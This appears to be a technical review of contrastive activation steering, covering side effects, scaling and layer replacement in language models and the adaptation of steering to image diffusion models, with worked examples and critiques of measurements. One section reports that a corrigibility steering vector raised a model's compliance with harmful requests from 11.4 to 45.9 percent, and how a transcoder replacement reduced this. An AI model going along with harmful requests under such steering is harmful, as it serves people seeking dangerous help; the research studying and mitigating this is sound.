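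For a poorly steerable dataset, Braun found that other linear classifiers could still separate the two groups of activations completely. This does not show that a better steering direction exists, because Braun trained and plotted the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups.

### Does steering work better in larger models?

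*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that CAA had less effect in larger models. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* concludes that steering degrades larger models less, though one of its own measurements suggests the opposite.

| Source | Models | Measurement | Result in the larger models |
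|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B, 13B and 70B | Largest change in refusal when adding or subtracting the vector once | Smaller effect |
| *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | Largest average effect over a range of strengths | About the same effect |
| *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | Coherence of replies as strength increases | Slower decline |
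| *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | MMLU at strength 2, with vectors from five or more pairs | Loss of 7 to 14 percent in 70B, gain of 2 to 4 percent in 8B |

Ali and colleagues fitted the curve y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x), where y is the largest effect and x is the number of parameters, apparently in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. But a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points of this kind, so the good fit is little evidence that the curve holds at other sizes. Ali and colleagues suggest that the additional computation in a larger model outweighs the vector's effect.

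The first two rows of the table may be compatible. Positive steering increased the intended behaviours at strengths up to about 2 in Llama 3 8B and up to about 6 in the 70B model. The larger model's curve looked like a stretched version of the smaller one's, so the larger model would respond less at any fixed strength even if both could reach the same maximum. The MMLU result is harder to reconcile with the claim that larger models resist damage. It suggests a model can keep writing coherently while losing knowledge.

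### Effects on other behaviours

A vector for one behaviour often changes others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured this for 67 behaviours, including concision, thoroughness and refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made vectors by averaging differences in activations, as CAA does, and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. They applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, and a language model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

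Between 33 and 50 percent of the possible cross-effects were statistically significant, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Steering often made replies either more elaborate and proactive or more terse, and this contrast accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in the cross-effects.

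The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors cannot predict this asymmetry, because it is the same in either order. It also explained at most 19 percent of the variation in cross-effects. Raj compared the seven Llama 2 behaviours in four models and also found only a weak relationship, with a rank correlation of 0.29.

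Ong and colleagues instead forecast the effects from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary, unsteered replies per model. They train a linear probe for each behaviour, which estimates the behaviour's score from the activations at a later layer. They also fit a linear map, W, that predicts the activations at this later layer from those at the layer where they add the vector, four or five layers earlier. The forecast for the effect of vector vᵢ on behaviour j is

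forecast = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

where rⱼ is the probe for behaviour j. A positive result means that steering should strengthen the behaviour, and a negative result that it should weaken it.

Suppose the steering vector is (3, 0) and the probe for concision is (0, −1). Their dot product is 0, so a direct comparison predicts no effect. But if the layers in between turn (3, 0) into (3, 1.5), the dot product with the probe becomes −1.5, and the method predicts less concise replies. Because the method uses a vector for the steered behaviour and a probe for the affected one, its forecast of how steering one behaviour affects another can differ from its forecast for the reverse. It also works for affected behaviours that have no usable steering vector.

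The researchers tested the forecasts on behaviours whose cross-effects they had withheld, and only for the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reliably. Among the tenth of cross-effects that the method forecast to be largest, it got the direction right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of all the effects of a new vector was less accurate, with a correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured ranking. Repeating the measurement on different prompts gave correlations of 0.83 to 0.91.

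The forecasts were also worse at predicting the size of effects than a simple average of how much each behaviour had changed under other vectors. But calculating that average requires steering experiments, so the forecasts can still help developers decide which side effects to test for. They cannot replace the tests, because they got about a quarter of the most prominent directions of change wrong. The measurements also depend on a language-model judge. A second judge agreed closely with it, but human raters reproduced its ordering on only four of the fifteen behaviours they checked.

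### Replacing a layer to protect other behaviours

Some methods try to limit side effects by steering only when a classifier detects toxicity, or by exchanging toxicity for helpfulness. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces supervised transcoder replacement, which changes the part of the network that receives the vector. The method targets a serious side effect. In their tests, adding a CAA vector for corrigibility to Gemma-3-4B raised the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 11.4 to 45.9 percent.

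A transcoder is a wide layer that imitates an MLP but uses only a few of its units at a time. In the Llama version, 128 of 131,072 units are active for each token. The superposition conjecture implies that concepts overlap in an ordinary MLP, and the hope is that they lie further apart in a wider layer with fewer active units.

Yu and colleagues replace one MLP with a transcoder and train it together with a temporary steering vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training has three equally weighted goals. With steering on, the model should choose corrigible answers, and its replies to harmful requests should stay close to the original model's. With steering off, all its outputs should stay close to the original model's. The researchers then freeze the transcoder, discard the temporary vector and compute an ordinary CAA vector from the activations of 256 transcoder units that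 they selected before training.

The result was tested on corrigibility questions and on 1,073 harmful requests from datasets not used in training. All figures are percentages, and all steering used strength 2.

| Model | Measure | Original, unsteered | Original, CAA | Replacement, unsteered | Replacement, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Corrigibility | 77.1 | 80.3 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Harmful compliance | 11.4 | 45.9 | 10.9 | 14.5 |
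| Gemma-3-12B | Corrigibility | 73.2 | 81.5 | 78.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Harmful compliance | 10.9 | 32.8 | 11.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Corrigibility | 76.7 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful compliance | 17.2 | 25.8 | 16.3 | 14.4 |

The replacement removed most of the increase in harmful compliance in both Gemma models and brought Llama's harmful compliance below its original level. Corrigibility with steering stayed about the same or improved.

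However, the replacement made all three models more corrigible even without steering, so the vector contributed less. CAA raised corrigibility by 3.2 percentage points in the original Gemma-3-4B but by only 1.0 with the replacement. The gain fell from 8.3 to 5.9 points in Gemma-3-12B and from 6.4 to 3.0 in Llama. Some of the reduction in harmful compliance may therefore come from weaker steering, and a comparison at a single strength cannot show how much. The experiments also cover only one target behaviour. Plain CAA needs no training, but with the replacement a developer would have to decide in advance which other behaviours to protect, then train a new layer.

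## How is the method carried over to image diffusion models?

Adding a vector to an activation takes the same arithmetic in an image model as in a language model, but choosing which activations to change is harder. For Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues had to choose a layer and a strength. A diffusion model has several types of layer where the vector could be added. It also runs all of them at every denoising step, on hundreds or thousands of patches, and usually twice per step because of classifier-free guidance.

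In *CASteer*, Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to diffusion models with cross-attention. They steer the outputs of the cross-attention layers, make a separate vector for each layer and denoising step, and average over patches. They mainly aim to remove concepts from images, but also show examples of adding them.

### Building the vectors

To make vectors for baroque style, one prompts the model with "a picture of a man, baroque style" and "a picture of a man", starting both pictures from the same noise. While the model generates them, one saves the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step. Each saved output contains one vector per patch. Averaging over the patches, and then over many such pairs of prompts, leaves one average with the concept and one without it for each layer i and step t. The steering vector is their difference, scaled to length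 1:

d(i, t) = mean output with the concept − mean output without it

s(i, t) = d(i, t) / ‖d(i, t)‖

The double bars stand for the length of the vector. A model with N cross-attention layers that takes T steps needs N × T vectors per concept. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net model, has 16 such layers, so a run of 50 steps needs 800 vectors.

The formula in the paper divides by the squared length, which would not give a vector of length 1. For example, the difference (3, 4) has length 5. Dividing it by 25 gives (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2, while dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Gaintseva and colleagues treat the dot product of an activation with the vector as the length of the activation's projection, and they state that removal at their default strength leaves the activation's length unchanged. Both are true only if the vector has length 1, so the square is almost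 certainly a misprint. *Attribute Vector Steering in Stable Diffusion* (2025), a programming guide with a separate implementation, scales the vectors to length 1.

For concrete concepts, such as the cartoon dog Snoopy, the researchers use 50 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair name the same everyday category from the image dataset ImageNet, and one adds the concept, as in "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird). For abstract concepts, such as nudity or violence, they combine 15 descriptions of people with 14 contexts to make 210 pairs. They tested the effect of dataset size with Snoopy, making vectors from three separate sets of prompts at each size. The results were similar for all sizes from 50 pairs upwards.

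These pairs compare presence with absence, whereas the Llama 2 pairs compared opposites. Every positive prompt is also longer than its partner, so length could be a confound.

Scaling every vector to length 1 also discards information about how much the concept changes each layer's output. Dividing the differences of all layers by the same number would preserve their relative sizes.

To remove a concept, CASteer subtracts from the cross-attention output at each patch a multiple of the vector that depends on how much of the concept the patch contains. The CASteer results below all use this rule, so they are evidence about where and when to intervene, but not about plain CAA with a fixed strength.

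### What averaging over patches loses

In the Llama 2 method, the researchers knew which token to record, because only the answer letter differed. Images have no equivalent patch, because a hat can be in a different place in each image and a style is present throughout. Averaging over all patches avoids having to find the concept, but it favours concepts that fill the image.

Suppose a picture has four patches, and the first coordinate measures the concept. A hat changes one patch by (4, 0), and a slight background shift changes the other three by (0, 1). The average difference is (1, 0.75), or (0.8, 0.6) after scaling to length 1, so much of the vector describes the background. If a style changes all four patches by (4, 0) and the background shifts in the same way, the average is (4, 0.75), which scales to about (0.98, 0.18), so the vector describes nearly pure style.

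Averaging over pairs will not remove the background part if, for example, hats tend to come with a closer view of the head.

Using the same noise for both pictures helps most in the first denoising step. The two runs then receive identical noisy images, so every difference between their activations comes from the prompts. From the second step onwards, the images differ too, and the recorded differences include any layout changes the extra words caused.

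### Why steer cross-attention?

In the models that Gaintseva and colleagues used, the prompt affects the image mainly through cross-attention layers. Changing the output of one of these layers changes what each image patch receives from the prompt. It does not directly change the outputs of the self-attention and MLP layers, although later layers do process the changed result.

One could instead change the text vectors before they reach the image network. Gaintseva and colleagues give a mathematical argument against this. For small changes, the effect of the text vectors on the cross-attention outputs is approximately linear:

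change in outputs ≈ G × change in text vectors

Here G is a matrix of derivatives. Any change in the outputs that one can produce through the text can also be made directly, so the best possible intervention on the outputs is at least as good as the best possible intervention on the text. Some direct changes cannot be made through the text, because the text vectors contain too few numbers for G to produce every possible change in the outputs. In SDXL, a larger U-Net model, the text vectors contain about 158,000 numbers, while the output of a single cross-attention layer can contain over a million.

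The argument is correct, but little about CASteer follows from it, because CASteer uses one direction per layer for all patches, a tiny part of what direct changes to the outputs allow. Experiments are needed to determine whether an averaged difference works better in the outputs than in the text.

The researchers compared several places inside the image network, using the removal of Snoopy as the test. The table gives two measures. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a text, here one naming Snoopy, so a lower score means better removal. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of pictures by the statistics of their features. Here the sets are pictures of Mickey Mouse made with and without steering, so a lower FID means less unwanted change.

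| Steered activations | CLIP score for Snoopy | FID for Mickey Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | – |
| Keys and values in cross-attention | 62.8 | 43.5 |
| Outputs of individual attention heads | 48.9 | 67.3 |
| Full cross-attention outputs | 48.7 | 68.5 |

The paper attributes these numbers to Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the scores in the first and last rows match its results for SDXL. Steering the heads separately gave almost the same results as steering the full outputs. Steering keys and values removed less of Snoopy but also changed Mickey less, so it may have been a weaker intervention. A fair comparison would adjust the strengths until both methods removed Snoopy equally well.

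Gaintseva and colleagues also tried steering outside cross-attention and report that the images no longer looked like the model's normal output, but they give no measurements.

### How many layers to steer

CAA usually changes a single layer of a language model. But when Gaintseva and colleagues tried to remove the anger from a portrait of an angry man in SDXL, steering any one cross-attention layer had a negligible effect. A likely reason is that every cross-attention layer receives the same prompt, so if steering removes the anger from one layer's output, the word "angry" can reintroduce it at the next.

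Steering most of the layers removed the anger but could also change the layout of the picture and the identity of the man. The researchers found that steering only the last layers was a better compromise. They tested this on two other concepts, Van Gogh's style and Snoopy, by steering the last 36 of SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers. This was enough to remove Van Gogh's style, and it changed pictures in other artists' styles less, with an average difference of 0.12 instead of 0.19 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. For Snoopy, however, the CLIP score fell only to 57.2, compared with 48.7 when they steered every layer.

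The researchers suggest that the last layers are sufficient for concepts that are mostly texture, but not for objects. This rule is based on only two concepts, but it fits how these networks work. The last 36 layers are in the half of the U-Net that expands the coarse grid back to full size. By then, the network has already processed the whole picture once in that denoising step.

### Pictures made from the vectors alone

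One can check what a set of steering vectors encodes by using it in place of the prompt. Gaintseva and colleagues gave the model a meaningless placeholder prompt and replaced the output of every cross-attention layer with the steering vector for that layer and step, so the model received no other information from the text.

The vectors for "angry" and "happy" produced angry and happy faces, though in particular artistic styles. The vectors for "hat" and "polka dot dress" produced girls and women wearing them, but never men. The prompts for these concepts had the form "a girl with a hat" and "a girl", so the subtraction should have removed the girl. Either some of the girl remained in the vector, or the model associates these items with women and generates a female wearer anyway.

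The Snoopy vectors give some support to the second explanation. The researchers made them from prompts such as "fish with Snoopy" and "fish", but the pictures showed a boy with Snoopy and no fish. The example prompts don't mention a boy. The vectors may encode "accompanied by Snoopy" and not just Snoopy. If so, adding them to a picture might also add a companion.

This test lets researchers see a confound that would not show up in any score. But the model must produce a complete picture from very little information, so they cannot always tell which parts of the picture come from the vectors and which the model has added.

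The researchers also made vectors for about 3,000 tokens from SDXL's vocabulary and plotted them in two dimensions. They report a structure similar to that of word vectors. This suggests that the vectors reflect meaning more generally, but the plots are the only evidence.

### Other places to intervene

Some earlier methods for U-Nets changed the activations at the bottleneck, the coarse grid in the middle of the network. Kwon, Jeong and Uh named these activations "h-space" in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (2023) and found directions that change features of the picture. Li and colleagues later trained a vector for each concept and added it at the bottleneck. Gaintseva and colleagues object that bottleneck methods depend on the architecture and give imprecise control. The first objection is clearly right, since an ordinary diffusion transformer doesn't shrink its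 grid and so has no bottleneck. They offer no direct comparison to support the second. Other methods intervene at the normalisation layers, which rescale activations between operations and exist in both U-Nets and diffusion transformers.

Diffusion transformers with joint attention have no separate cross-attention, so *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers the text side of the model. In 19 of FLUX.1's 57 blocks, text tokens and image patches have separate residual streams, and SHIFT changes the text stream as it leaves each of these blocks. It also changes a summary vector of the whole prompt, which the model uses to adjust all its blocks.

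The steering vectors are again average differences between prompts with and without the concept, using 20 pairs for objects and styles and 135 for nudity. SHIFT keeps a separate direction for each of the 512 text positions in each block instead of averaging over tokens, much as Activation Addition subtracted its two prompts position by position. After adding the directions, SHIFT rescales each token's activation to its original length. A classifier adjusts the strength but not the directions.

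Konovalova and colleagues compared separate directions with a single average in a variant of the method that steers the output of joint attention. At the same strength, separate directions lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.3 to 15.9, while the average lowered it only to 22.8. These scores are on a different scale from CASteer's. Separate directions also changed pictures of Mickey Mouse more, with an FID of 112.0 compared with 99.7 for the average. As with keys and values in CASteer, part of the difference may be because one intervention is stronger than the other.

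They chose the end of the block because the residual stream adds each block's output to its input. Suppose one number in a text activation enters a block as 2 without the concept and 5 with it, and the block adds 1 or 3 respectively. The number then leaves the block as 3 without the concept and 8 with it. Correcting only what the block adds gives 2 + 3 = 5, because the difference in the incoming number remains. Adding the difference between the outgoing numbers, which is 5, gives the intended 3 + 5 = 8.

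This reasoning applies to a single block. SHIFT steers 19 consecutive blocks, so from the second block onwards the incoming activation already contains earlier shifts, and adding the full difference again would overshoot. The method also multiplies a direction of length 1 by a strength the researchers choose, so it never adds the exact difference.

The experimental evidence is better. Steering the output of joint attention lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.0 to 18.6, and steering the end of the block lowered it to 18.7. Steering the end of the block changed other pictures less, with an FID of 40.1 instead of 74.2 for Pikachu and 37.2 instead of 56.4 for dogs. Because both removed Snoopy about equally well, different steering strengths explain this result less easily. SHIFT also lowered the Snoopy score from 29.2 to 18.8 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, another model with joint attention.

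Researchers have also used this idea to steer diffusion models that generate audio, where the activations represent stretches of sound instead of regions of an image.

### Does each denoising step need its own vector?

CASteer's basic version has a different vector for every step, which seems sensible because the image changes from almost pure noise to a finished picture. A single vector recorded at the first step would take much less computation, because the pictures don't have to be finished. Konovalova and colleagues measured 0.57 seconds per prompt for the first step of FLUX.1-dev, which takes 28 steps, and 13.33 seconds for the full run.

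They tested this on the four-step FLUX.1-schnell, again by removing Snoopy. All the rows below except the first include steering of the summary vector.

| Steered blocks | Steered steps | Vectors | CLIP score for Snoopy | FID for Mickey Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering at all | – | – | 28.0 | – |
| Summary vector only | – | – | 26.5 | 25.0 |
| All 19 | All four | One per step | 18.7 | 51.6 |
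| All 19 | All four | First step's, reused | 18.7 | 51.7 |
| All 19 | First two | First step's, reused | 18.8 | 51.4 |
| All 19 | Last two | First step's, reused | 26.5 | 25.2 |
| 0 to 6 | All four | First step's, reused | 21.7 | 43.4 |
| 6 to 12 | All four | First step's, reused | 24.9 | 33.9 |
| 12 to 18 | All four | First step's, reused | 26.2 | 28.2 |

Reusing the first step's vectors worked as well as having one set per step. Measurements by Konovalova and colleagues suggest that this is because steering in the last two steps, the third and fourth, has practically no effect. The scores are the same as those from changing the summary vector alone. The paper describes the result as temporal invariance, but the concept's direction does change, and its cosine similarity with the first step's direction is highest at the second step and lower at the third and fourth.

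A separate analysis of FLUX.1-schnell, which Konovalova and colleagues cite, fits this explanation. It estimates that features in the text stream account for 89.9 percent of the influences it traced in the first step and 5.4 percent in the last. The text stream has little influence by the end, so adding a vector to it then has little effect.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Gaintseva and colleagues found that reusing the first step's vectors gave worse results than using a full set of vectors for 50 steps.

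| Measure | One vector per step | First step's, reused |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score for Snoopy | 45.8 | 48.6 |
| FID for Mickey Mouse | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| FID for dogs | 31.8 | 52.1 |
| FID for legislators | 40.9 | 62.8 |

Removal was only slightly worse with first-step vectors than with vectors recorded at every step, but the pictures of dogs and legislators changed considerably more. Gaintseva and colleagues conclude that first-step vectors work when no distilled version of the model exists. That is true for removal, but the larger changes to unrelated images are a reason to record every step in this model.

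One can also choose when to start steering. *Attribute Vector Steering in Stable Diffusion* added an anime vector to SDXL and found that strong steering changed a dog's posture as well as the drawing style. Starting at the third of 20 steps preserved the posture better, but starting halfway through made the vector too weak to be useful, even at higher strengths. These observations come from a few pictures without measurements, but they agree with the FLUX results about the importance of the early steps. The model settles the layout early, which is also when steering works best, so there may be only a few steps in which one can change the style and keep the composition.

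### Which guidance run to steer

With classifier-free guidance, one can steer the prompted run, the empty run or both, and the choice affects the strength. Suppose that steering changes a noise estimate by a small amount e, and that this amount is the same in both runs. The guidance formula, empty + w × (prompted − empty), then gives three different results:

| Steered run | Change in the guided estimate | With w = 5 |
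|---|---|---|
| Both | e | e |
| Prompted only | w × e | 5e |
| Empty only | (1 − w) × e | −4e |

Steering both runs adds the same change to each, so it cancels out of the difference in the brackets and guidance doesn't amplify it. Steering only the prompted run makes the vector act like part of the prompt, and guidance amplifies it fivefold. Steering only the empty run would push the picture in the opposite direction. In practice the two runs have different activations and won't respond identically, but the table shows why steering strengths can't be compared without knowing which runs each method changes.

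The guide records activations only from the prompted run, which makes sense because the empty-prompt run is the same with and without the concept until the images diverge. Its simplified example code then adds the vector to both runs. Gaintseva and colleagues do not discuss which runs to use when describing the method. The choice does not arise for FLUX.1-schnell, which runs without guidance.

### Vectors from a distilled model

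Distilled models make the construction much simpler, because a one-step model has no later steps to record. Gaintseva and colleagues made their SDXL vectors in SDXL-Turbo, a distilled version, using one denoising step and no guidance, then used each layer's vector in all 30 steps of the full SDXL. This requires 70 vectors, one per cross-attention layer, instead of 2,100. On one graphics processor, processing 50 pairs took 7 minutes and 210 pairs took 28 minutes.

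The borrowed vectors lowered SDXL's CLIP score for Snoopy from 74.3 to 48.7. In SANA, a diffusion transformer that still has cross-attention, vectors from its one-step version lowered the score from 79.7 to 48.2. Vectors made in Stable Diffusion 1.4 also worked in version 1.5. The vectors transfer because the models in each pair have layers of the same size and closely related weights, so a direction in one can have a similar meaning in the other.

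These results show that the transfer works, but not how much effectiveness is lost, because Gaintseva and colleagues did not make vectors in the full SDXL for comparison. Konovalova and colleagues made this comparison for FLUX by steering FLUX.1-dev with its own vectors and with vectors from FLUX.1-schnell. For Snoopy, the CLIP score fell from 27.4 to 16.4 with the FLUX.1-dev vectors and to 17.0 with the FLUX.1-schnell vectors. For nudity, a detector's count of exposed body parts fell from 605 to 152 and 156, respectively.

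For nudity, the cosine similarity between the two sets of vectors averaged 0.71 over the 19 blocks, or an angle of about 45 degrees. The similarity with the vector for a different concept was 0.25, and unrelated random directions would average 0. Braun had similarly found that vectors pointing in different directions steered Llama 2 about equally well. A vector therefore doesn't have to match the model's own average difference closely to remove a concept, although the parts that don't match could still affect other images.

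## What happens to images that should stay the same?

A method that removes Snoopy from pictures should not change images whose prompts do not involve the steered concept. Plain CAA adds the same vector to every input, whether or not the prompt involves that concept. The visible effect on an image depends on how the later layers process the added vector, so researchers have to measure it.

### How to measure unwanted change

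The basic test is to generate each picture twice from the same prompt and seed, once with steering and once without, so any difference comes from the steering. Researchers commonly use four measures.

Image-embedding similarity compares the two pictures through an image encoder, a network that converts a picture into a vector. If e(x) is the vector for the unsteered picture and e(x′) the vector for the steered one, the measure is their cosine similarity:

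similarity = e(x) · e(x′) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(x′)‖)

Identical pictures score 1. The encoder responds mainly to what a picture shows, so two pictures that differ only in how the dog's head is turned may still score close to 1.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the pictures location by location. Both pictures go through an image-recognition network, and the measure adds up the squared differences between their activations:

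LPIPS = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p ‖w_l ⊙ (f_lp(x) − f_lp(x′))‖²

Here f_lp(x) is the activation at layer l and location p, scaled to length 1, and N_l is the number of locations in that layer. The operator ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the weights w_l are learned from people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Despite its name, LPIPS measures difference, so identical pictures score 0. It can detect a change in layout that embedding similarity would miss.

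The CLIP score compares a picture with a text. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The original definition is

CLIP score = 2.5 × max(cos(image, text), 0)

Many papers report the CLIP score as 250 times the cosine similarity between image and caption, and others as 100 times. Gaintseva and colleagues appear to use both scales. Their unsteered pictures of Snoopy score 78.5 and their pictures made from everyday captions score 31.34, but both correspond to a cosine of about 0.31. A CLIP score can show that a picture still looks like Mickey Mouse, but it can't show whether steering changed other details of the picture.

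FID works on whole sets of pictures. A recognition network converts each picture into 2,048 features, and the formula compares the two sets' statistics:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

In this formula, μ is a set's average feature vector, and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how the features vary individually and together. Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With one feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation.

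FID compares the set of steered pictures with the set of originals, so it can miss changes to individual pictures. Suppose two prompts give pictures with feature values of 1 and 5, and steering swaps the pictures. The mean is still 3 and the standard deviation is still 2, so FID is 0, although the value for each prompt has changed by 4. FID is also 0 when steering rearranges any number of pictures among their prompts, however many features are measured. CLIP scores computed with each prompt would reveal the swap if one prompt asks for a dog and the other for a boat, but not if both ask for dogs and the scores use only the text "dog". Embedding similarity and LPIPS, computed between each steered picture and its original, would detect the change in both cases.

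### FID against photographs and against unsteered images

Papers on steering report two different quantities as FID. One compares the steered model's pictures with real photographs and measures general quality. The other compares them with the same model's unsteered pictures and measures how much steering changed them.

Gaintseva and colleagues report both. To measure general quality, they steered Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove nudity and generated pictures from 30,000 captions in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. FID against the photographs was 14.04 without steering and 13.28 with it, so the steered pictures were slightly closer to the photographs, perhaps because everyday photographs rarely contain nudity. This is good evidence that quality did not fall, but the individual pictures could still have changed a great deal.

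The FIDs given earlier for removing Snoopy, such as 40.9 for legislators in the same model, measure how much the steered pictures differ from the unsteered ones. They would be 0 if steering had changed nothing.

The FID scores of 13.28 and 40.9 are not directly comparable. FID tends to be higher when the sets are small, and the Snoopy test used only 800 pictures per concept, too few to estimate how 2,048 features vary together. FID also has no natural unit for how large a change looks. For SDXL, FID for legislators was 27.4, and Gaintseva and colleagues describe most of the pictures of other concepts as almost identical to the originals.

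### The blurring experiment

The most direct test of plain CAA on unrelated images is in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. The test imitated a safety filter that should blur a picture if it contains a forbidden concept and otherwise leave it unchanged. To avoid publishing offensive pictures, the researchers used six harmless concepts in place of forbidden ones: bananas, phones, castles, apples, astronauts and elephants.

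For each stand-in, GPT-4 wrote 32 prompts and a version of each that described a blurred image. For example, "A banana on a picnic blanket" became "A heavily blurred image of a banana on a picnic blanket". The CAA vector is the average activation for the blurred-image prompts minus the average for the originals. The researchers added this vector in the normalisation layers of DMD2, a distilled U-Net model that makes a picture in one denoising step.

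They tested the vectors on 16 new prompts per concept, such as a banana lying on a windowsill, and on 16 unrelated prompts, such as a golden retriever running in a park or a close-up of tree bark. To measure blur, they used the CLIP score between each picture and the text "A blurry image". They also measured how similar each steered picture was to its unsteered original.

Averaged over the six concepts, the two groups became blurrier to a similar degree and drifted about equally far from their originals as the strength increased. In the published examples, at strengths from 0 to 1, plain CAA blurs bananas and everything else alike. In the other half of the experiment, a classifier adjusted the strength to the input, which kept most of the blur to pictures of the target concept.

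Even a perfectly estimated vector would have had this effect. Both prompts in every pair mention a banana, so the banana cancels in the subtraction and only the blur remains. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures bananas and the second measures blur. If a sharp banana is at (3, 0) and a blurred one is at (3, 4), the vector is (0, 4). Adding it to a sharp dog at (0, 0) gives (0, 4), which is as blurred as the banana.

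Now suppose that heavy blur makes the bananas less recognisable, so the blurred banana is at (2, 4). The vector becomes (−1, 4), and the dog moves to (−1, 4). A better set of prompts could remove the stray −1, but the dog would still be blurred. White's blur vector for faces worked in the same way, but in that case it was useful for the vector to contain only blur.

One could test this explanation by checking whether the six vectors point in nearly the same direction, and whether the vector made from castles blurs bananas about as well as the one made from bananas.

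Plain CAA therefore could not have won the comparison with the classifier, because its vector contains almost no information about which pictures to blur. Beyond the arithmetic, the experiment provides evidence that the later layers of a real network do not filter the shift out of unrelated images. However, because blur is also a loss of quality, the score for "A blurry image" might rise if steering simply damaged the pictures. A neutral attribute, such as a colour, would have made it easier to distinguish the intended change from damage.

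### Why a fixed shift reaches every image

Removing a concept with a fixed vector causes the same problem as adding one. Suppose that the first coordinate measures the concept, the second stands for everything else, and the steering vector is (3, 0). Subtracting it from an activation that contains the concept works as intended:

(3, 2) − (3, 0) = (0, 2)

An unrelated activation already has none of the concept, but loses the same amount:

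(0, 2) − (3, 0) = (−3, 2)

A value of 0 already meant that the concept was absent. The model may never produce −3 by itself, and the later layers might treat it as the opposite of the concept or respond unpredictably. More contrast pairs would not help, because (3, 0) already has the correct direction and length for the first activation.

The same thing happens within a single picture. If Snoopy is sitting on a lawn, grass patches that start near (0, 2) end up near (−3, 2), while Snoopy's patches end up at (0, 2).

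In general, plain CAA changes every activation h by the same αv. For small shifts, the resulting change in the picture is approximately

change in picture ≈ α J(h) v

where J(h) is a matrix of derivatives that describes how the picture responds to small changes in the activation. The shift αv is the same for every input, but J(h) is not. A picture stays as it was only if the later layers happen to ignore the direction v for that particular input.

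This does seem to happen sometimes. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) describes adding fixed vectors to activations in FLUX.1. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. An anime vector changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect for a prompt like "A person". The paper suggests that each kind of image may have its own local set of features, and that steering may work only within that set. This evidence comes from examples and involves a different kind of vector in one layer, so it does not contradict the blurring experiment. But it shows that a shift can reach an activation without visibly changing the picture.

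Steering inevitably shifts unrelated activations when both the direction and the amount are fixed, but the amount can vary with the input. Butt and colleagues describe activation-steering methods for image generators as all using x′ = x + αv with a fixed v. In CASteer, v is fixed but α depends on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) makes a similar comparison with a rank-1 LoRA, a small trained change to a weight matrix. The LoRA also pushes activations along a single direction, but by an amount that varies between tokens and between prompts.

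### Subtracting a constant amount

In an appendix to the CASteer paper, Gaintseva and colleagues subtracted the Snoopy vectors from the cross-attention outputs of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at a fixed strength and compared the results with those of CASteer's usual rule. They calculated FID between steered and unsteered images.

| Amount subtracted | CLIP score for Snoopy | CLIP score for Mickey Mouse | FID for Mickey Mouse |
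|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 74.7 | – |
| Constant, strength 1 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 51.5 |
| Constant, strength 2 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 141.1 |
| CASteer's rule | 45.8 | 70.4 | 93.0 |

At strength 1, constant subtraction hardly affected either character's CLIP score, but FID for Mickey rose to 51.5. The pictures were still recognisable as Mickey but had changed, which the CLIP score alone would not have shown. At strength 2, Mickey's CLIP score fell by 4.0 points, about two-thirds of the 5.8-point drop for Snoopy, the character the vector was meant to remove.

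The paper also tested Receler, which trains small additional modules to erase a concept. In its more aggressive setting, Receler changed Mickey (FID 143.5) about as much as constant subtraction did at strength 2. But Receler lowered the Snoopy score to 45.7, while constant subtraction left most of Snoopy in place.

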